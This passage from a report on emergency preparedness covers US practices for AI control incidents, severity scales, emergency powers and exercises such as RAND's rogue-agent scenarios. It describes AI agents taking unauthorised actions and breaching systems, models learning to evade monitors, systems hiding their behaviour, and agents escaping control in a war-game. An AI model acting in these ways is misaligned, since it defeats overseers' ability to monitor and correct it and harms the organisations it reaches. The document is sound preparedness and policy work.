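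Some of the advice goes beyond ordinary cyber security. When an agent misbehaves, the developer should pause similar agents too. This makes sense after an attack in which most of the activity came from copies of one model. Developers should also have people verify the key facts of an incident, and check them with models from outside the original model's family. Human verification is probably more important, since leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should have a shutdown policy for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them.

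Restarting a model that misbehaved during training is particularly difficult because penalising the behaviour that the monitors caught might teach the model to avoid the monitors. According to the National Law Review, the practices therefore call for recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

### What the practices leave to others

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. An organisation that does none of these things but is attacked by someone else's agent gets little guidance. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by four developers' agents between July and October 2026. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside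 party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected. The article's author co-founded a security company and so has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the intended audience is clear from the agencies' document.

The agencies' definition also excludes agents that follow an attacker's instructions, even when the attacker hid them in a web page for the agent to read. The South Korean thefts would not count as a control incident either. CISA's November alert covers attackers who use agents, but its advice is about protecting networks and containing intrusions, not keeping patients alive while the network is down.

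*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, quotes a broader aim from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, that of minimising the effect on critical services if AI systems fail. The October practices meet only part of that aim. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response and is considering a section on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

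Hospitals can start keeping their activity logs for six months now, in case they learn of an AI intrusion late. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system, and Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's intrusions. Six months would have been long enough in both cases. A hospital that deleted its logs after 90 days, as many organisations do, would have had six days to save its evidence in the first case and would already have lost it in the second.

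### Rating the severity of an attack

Once an attack has begun, responders need a common way to describe how serious it is. The US government uses a six-level scale, which Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, summarises as follows:

- Level 0, white: unconfirmed or insignificant
- Level 1, green: unlikely to have wider consequences
- Level 2, yellow: could have wider consequences
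- Level 3, orange: likely to have a measurable effect on areas such as public safety or the economy
- Level 4, red: likely to have significant consequences
- Level 5, black: an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives

A rating is most useful if each level is tied to an action. For example, the region could call up its reserves at orange without waiting for proof that the attack is as bad as it looks.

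Officials may group related cyber incidents when judging their significance, but the scale does not combine a cyberattack with an outbreak. An attack rated orange stays orange even when the hospitals are already full, although it would do much more harm then. The region therefore needs its own rule, such as treating an attack as one level higher whenever more than 90 per cent of beds are occupied.

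Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also uses six categories but numbers them in the opposite direction, so Category 1 is a national emergency. Officials from the two countries should describe an attack's severity in words, because an American could take "level 1" to mean a minor incident when a British colleague means a national emergency.

The scale appears in the draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which the government first published in 2016. CISA released the draft in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. Matthews still described it as a draft in November 2026, so its arrangements may not be final. Under the draft, a coordination group would direct federal operations in a major cyber incident. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would give victims technical help, and intelligence officials would analyse the attackers.

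These roles can conflict at a hospital. Investigators want the infected machines left untouched, while doctors want them wiped and working again. A stock of spare disks would let staff set the infected disks aside as evidence and start rebuilding the machines immediately. The coordination group deals only with the cyber incident, so someone else has to decide whether a nurse should carry paper charts or treat infected patients.

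### Responding to a loss of control over AI

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied a more extreme emergency, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment might not work if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommend a shared definition of such incidents, clear escalation procedures, and quick, flexible containment measures.

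The October practices define a control incident and tell developers to score each incident's severity, but they leave a common scoring method to future work. Two companies could therefore rate the same event differently, and neither rating would automatically lead a government to act.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers one possible scale for how much control people have lost. Its level 2 includes isolated incidents in products already in use, level 4 includes signs that a system is strategically hiding its behaviour, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The cyber scale measures expected damage instead. The attack on Hugging Face might rank fairly high for loss of control and much lower for expected damage, so a government would need both scales. A warning about loss of control could arrive while there was still time to prevent the damage.

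*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which concerns policy in China, proposes that developers announce in advance which dangerous abilities they test for, what test result would count as reaching a threshold, and what they would do if that happened. This helps only with dangers that someone has thought to test for.

Developers can restrict a model that is already on sale without shutting it down. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) lists blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling some of its abilities and restricting what it may be used for, with a full shutdown as the last resort. These measures hardly work on models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. For those models, planners have to rely on protecting the likely targets.

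A shutdown can itself harm people who depend on the model, so developers should know which customers provide essential services and, if there is time, warn them first.

The European Union's main plan for cyber emergencies, a blueprint that its member states adopted in June 2025, describes who does what in a large-scale incident. It relies partly on EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber agencies. The AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and fine a provider that refuses. This could remove a dangerous product from the market, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is already moving between networks. In Britain, the government's emergency committee, COBR, would coordinate the response to any emergency on this scale, and ministers could use the general emergency powers described below.

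### The dispute over emergency powers

The case for giving officials the power to halt a dangerous system is that they may need to act quickly. If attackers can use a stolen password within eight minutes, a minister who has to wait for a new law will act too late. A company may also hesitate to stop a profitable product, especially while it is unsure whether the danger is real.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that emergency powers are themselves dangerous. Many US states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but the wording often covers any man-made event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans considered it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and it fears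 that governors will respond to public anxiety instead of evidence.

Cato therefore wants an objective trigger for emergency declarations, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse within a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need new evidence and another vote. Legislatures would also specify which emergency powers apply to AI and exclude the broadest ones. During the pandemic, such limits often came late. Pennsylvania voters, for instance, did not cap emergency declarations at 21 days until 2021.

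The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Cato accepts that a governor must be able to act in the first hours, and the need for speed does not justify powers that last for months. But they disagree about the trigger. An independent body might need days to reach a finding, and it might have trouble finding people who are both independent and qualified if most experts work for AI companies.

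How much evidence an official should need before acting depends on what the action costs and how much damage it would prevent, as two invented examples show. Suppose that disconnecting a system for an hour costs $50,000, while leaving it connected for that hour during a real attack costs $5 million. Disconnecting is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the attack is real. A two-week national halt to a widely used model might cost $2 billion and prevent $10 billion of damage, so the chance would have to be above 20 per cent.

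But if the feared damage were $1 trillion, a 0.2 per cent chance would be enough. Nobody can reliably tell 0.2 per cent from 0.02 per cent for an event that has never happened, so an official who wanted the power could always claim the threshold had been met. This is the best reason to require independent evidence and a fixed expiry for broad measures, even when the possible harm is enormous.

A sensible compromise is to allow narrow, brief measures on weak evidence and to require more for anything broader or longer.

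| Measure | Who may order it | Evidence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one organisation's system | The person on duty | One credible alert | 4 hours |
| Suspend one model nationally | A named regulator, after calling the developer if possible | Records of harm, or of agents outside their limits | 72 hours |
| Restrict a whole class of AI systems | The head of government | A published finding by an independent technical body | 14 days, unless the legislature votes to continue |

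The times are a matter of judgement, but each should be long enough to gather the evidence the next measure requires. The orders should also exempt systems that hospitals and other essential services cannot yet replace, unless those systems are the source of the danger.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is roughly this kind of law. It lets ministers make emergency regulations quickly, but the regulations lapse seven days after they reach Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. But during the pandemic, ministers imposed lockdowns in England mainly under a 1984 public health law, which gave them about 28 days to get Parliament's approval. A legislature that limits emergency powers over AI therefore has to check whether officials could avoid the limits by using an older law on floods or disease.

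## Exercising the plan and judging readiness

A hospital may have given someone on every shift written permission to disconnect the records system. During an attack, that person may not know they have permission, or may be unable to reach the engineer who can pull the cable. An exercise can reveal these problems in advance. Exercises differ greatly in what they test, though, and an organisation can complete one without learning whether its plan works.

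### Three kinds of exercise

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, a facilitator describes an emergency to people around a table and asks what they would do. In a command-post exercise, managers work from their usual control rooms and use real telephones, while the organisers play the wards, the public and other agencies. In a live drill, staff do the physical work.

| Kind | At the hospital | What it can show | What it cannot show |
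|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Managers say who would disconnect the records system | Whether anyone has the authority, and whether two plans conflict | How long anything takes |
| Command post | The duty manager has to reach that person at 3 a.m. | How long messages and decisions take | Whether the wards can carry out the decision |
| Live drill | One ward works from paper for a shift | Whether those staff can do the task, and how quickly | Whether every ward could do it at once |

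The World Health Organization's Exercise Polaris II, in April 2026, was close to a command-post exercise. According to allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026), 600 health emergency experts from 26 countries and territories practised calling up emergency staff and sharing information as a fictional bacterium spread.

Live drills can endanger patients, so a hospital should not switch off the network in a full intensive care unit. It can instead drill one ward with the computers on standby, and its technicians can practise on a cyber range. NATO's seven-day Cyber Coalition 2026 exercise used a range, where about 1,800 participants defended digital copies of their own countries' systems while the organisers fed them alarming headlines and misinformation. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that one of Ireland's two teams lost control of its simulated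 power grid for 10 or 15 minutes, while the other never did. This result measures the teams' skill, but engineers would probably need longer to restart physical equipment.

### From a decision to a retest

The organisers should begin with the decision they want to test. Hurley reports in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that Howard Foard, who runs exercises for the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want an exercise. An answer such as "We don't know who gets the laboratory staff if two plans need them" gives the organisers something to test, while "We want to practise for a cyberattack" is too vague.

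They then write a scenario that forces someone to make the decision. It includes realistic obstacles, such as a tool that fails or, in one of Hurley's examples, a chief information officer stuck in a lift. Ideally, the writers don't work for the team they are testing.

The next step is to set the pass criteria, before the exercise starts. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, notes that one team may count an alert as a success while another also requires containment. If the teams choose a definition after the exercise, they will be tempted to pick the one they met.

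During the run, observers record times, failures and improvised workarounds. Each failure needs a named person to fix it and a date for retesting. Hsu points out that closing a repair ticket shows only that someone completed an action, so the team has to repeat the relevant test to find out whether the defence improved.

### A 72-hour exercise

Suppose the invented region has 30 laboratory specialists on duty. Its cyberattack plan needs 20 of them, because they must label samples and record results by hand when the network is down. Its outbreak plan needs 18 for extra disease testing. The region has exercised each plan separately, and both passed, with 10 specialists to spare in the cyberattack exercise and 12 in the outbreak exercise.

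The organisers now want to know who gets the specialists when both plans are running. Most of the new exercise takes place in control rooms, but laboratory staff also process dummy samples by hand.

| Hour | What happens | What the players must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital network fails in the third week of an outbreak | Whether to isolate the systems that still work |
| 6 | Both plans call for laboratory specialists | Who gets them |
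| 18 | False messages claim that the hospital's tests spread the disease | Who replies, and how to reach people who distrust the hospital |
| 30 | Card payments stop across the region | How patients get medicine and staff buy fuel |
| 48 | Technicians offer a partly repaired network | Whether to reconnect before the checks are complete |
| 72 | The exercise ends | |

The organisers choose six measures and set the pass marks beforehand. These are the invented results:

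| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the attack | 30 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Time to decide to isolate the network | 15 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Time to isolate it after the decision | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to restore the records system | 60 hours | 54 hours |
| Service kept running: urgent blood matches done within an hour | 95% | 71% |
| Performance under two loads: specialists supplied to both plans | 38 | 30 |

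The two plans together need 38 specialists, but the region has 30. The outbreak manager had already assigned 18 to disease testing, and nobody had the authority to move them. That left 12 for the paper system, which needed 20.

In the separate exercises, the laboratory had matched 98 per cent of urgent blood on time during the attack and 97 per cent during the outbreak. If the two problems had simply added up, it would have matched about 95 per cent on time when they occurred together. Most of the late matches therefore probably came from the competition for staff, which neither separate exercise could have revealed.

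The false messages and the payment failure make the shortage worse, because someone who understands the tests has to answer the messages, and a specialist who cannot buy petrol may not get to work. Losing two people would not have mattered with 10 to spare, but now every absence adds to the shortage.

Detecting and isolating the attack took 129 minutes. The decision took 95 of those minutes because the hospital had stored the deputy's phone number on the network that failed. Faster detection software could have saved at most 22 minutes, while a printed list of phone numbers might have saved more than an hour.

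The region trains clerks and porters to label samples and carry results, which reduces the number of specialists needed in an attack from 20 to 15. A laboratory outside the region agrees to take some of the outbreak samples, which reduces the number needed in an outbreak from 18 to 15. The total is now exactly 30, which leaves no margin for illness, so a university agrees to lend four more specialists. The region also gives one manager the power to move staff between the plans, with instructions to put urgent blood matching first.

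Three months later the region tests these changes with three specialists off sick. The decision to isolate the network takes 11 minutes. The laboratory should have 31 specialists, 27 of its own and four from the university, but two of the visitors are not authorised to use the hospital's machines, which leaves 29 when it needs 30. The region would have missed this if it had assumed that signing the agreement fixed the problem. The region authorises the visitors in advance and repeats only that part of the test.

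### RAND's exercises on AI crises

RAND ran four two-hour discussion exercises in spring 2025 about a cyberattack by AI agents. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

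When the scenario starts, an attack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted communications that AI agents could not reach, a way to shut down selected machines, and backup systems for finance, food and health care.

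These are informed opinions, since nobody tested whether a selective shutdown would work. RAND plans to repeat the scenario with some of these capabilities available, which would show whether they help players make better decisions. Under the official US practices of October 2026, developers should stop misbehaving agents and pause similar ones. This covers a small part of what the players wanted, but it is not a plan for shutting down infrastructure, and the exercises may not have prompted it.

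RAND's exercises have mostly tested hazards separately. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a biological crisis on its own. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes games that came closer to testing how hazards interact. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, players faced a China that exploited anger about jobs lost to AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. They struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and intrusion apart quickly enough to respond.

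### Government AI exercises of 2026

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. While the players were working out how to pressure its developer, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so pressuring the developer no longer helped.

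The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on the thresholds beforehand. They also could not decide what to protect first, because they had no baseline assessment of which essential systems were most exposed. It is unclear whether any of the three governments has since fixed either problem.

In the United States, the Army met 14 technology executives at the Pentagon in April for a half-day exercise about AI-driven attacks on its networks. A general left with 19 points for improvement, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which the Army wrote. The Army planned to begin pilots within 30 to 90 days. It had followed up on an earlier exercise, in September 2025, with a programme for adopting AI tools. But the April exercise was meant to speed up the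 adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, and some of the executives' companies sell such products, so it was unlikely to conclude that the Army should use fewer of them.

In July, members and staff of two committees of the House of Representatives simulated a crisis over Taiwan in which AI-assisted attacks disrupted ports, railways and airports. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that participants had to decide which networks to defend first.

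### Britain's pandemic exercises

Britain's Exercise Pegasus was much larger. Officials prepared for it with a tabletop exercise, Solaris, in which 17 local emergency partnerships complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. Pegasus then involved thousands of people across the UK on three core days in September and October 2025. The three days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a fictional new enterovirus, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). Ministers planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026.

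The early lessons in the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of the pandemic strategy it published that March, include consulting a wider range of scientists and having the four nations work more closely together. According to the government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the UK Health Security Agency will build new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and the government will add to its stocks of testing materials. The target date for improvements in England is 2030, so it is too early to count these commitments as lessons put into practice.

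The government has promised the full Pegasus report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three days. The Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended publishing such reports within three months of an exercise. Local planners had to wait for the details, although ministers could argue that Pegasus was not over until the recovery phase.

Past exercises give reason to worry that governments won't act on the lessons. Winter Willow, an influenza exercise in 2007, had more than 5,000 participants, according to the National Audit Office's *The government’s preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic*. Exercise Cygnus tested the response to influenza again in 2016. City AM's *Government ‘did not act on warnings’ from pre-Covid pandemic simulations, says audit* reports that auditors found ministers had not acted on what the two exercises revealed, and that plans lacked detail on school closures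 and support for jobs. By June 2020, when Covid was already widespread, officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus.

As publicly described, none of these exercises made an outbreak and a cyberattack compete for the same staff.

### What the AI companies are rehearsing

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reproduces the report. The executives expect the event to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months. Axios did not name the insiders, and their forecast is not evidence that such an attack is coming.

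The planning focuses on a public and political revolt, and mainly on educating members of Congress, who might otherwise legislate in haste. This may be useful, since bad emergency laws can do lasting damage, but the companies also have an interest in shaping the rules. Either way, it prepares for the reaction to a disaster, and would not by itself enable a company to tell a hospital which of the hospital's systems an agent had entered.

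OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Some of these scenarios may well be technical, but the statement included no results. Anthropic declined to comment. AI companies can't restart a water plant, but they could rehearse revoking an agent's access, saving its logs, warning the organisations it had reached and keeping a safe model available to hospitals that depend on one. They could then publish how long each task took.

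### Why passing proves so little

A written plan is evidence that someone has thought about the problem, but not that staff have read it or that the phone numbers are right. An exercise adds little if nobody set a pass mark or fixed what went wrong.

Even a genuine pass may be luck. A plan that works 70 per cent of the time will usually pass a single exercise, but it will pass three independent exercises in a row only about 34 per cent of the time. A plan that works 95 per cent of the time will pass all three about 86 per cent of the time, so three exercises are much better than one at telling the two plans apart.

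Repetition does not help if the organisation always picks a scenario it can handle. A hospital that could cope with six out of ten likely emergencies will pass every time if its managers choose from those six. They have reason to do so, because failing is embarrassing and they may lose their budget. If an outsider drew the scenario at random, the hospital would fail four times in ten. Pegasus avoided part of this problem by using a disease unlike those in previous pandemics. The region could go further by letting a neighbouring region choose the scenario and the starting time, and by judging managers on how many failures they have fixed and retested.

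Results also go out of date when a hospital changes its suppliers, software or staff. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about half of those who took part in an exercise will still be there three years later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, so hospitals need smaller drills in between.
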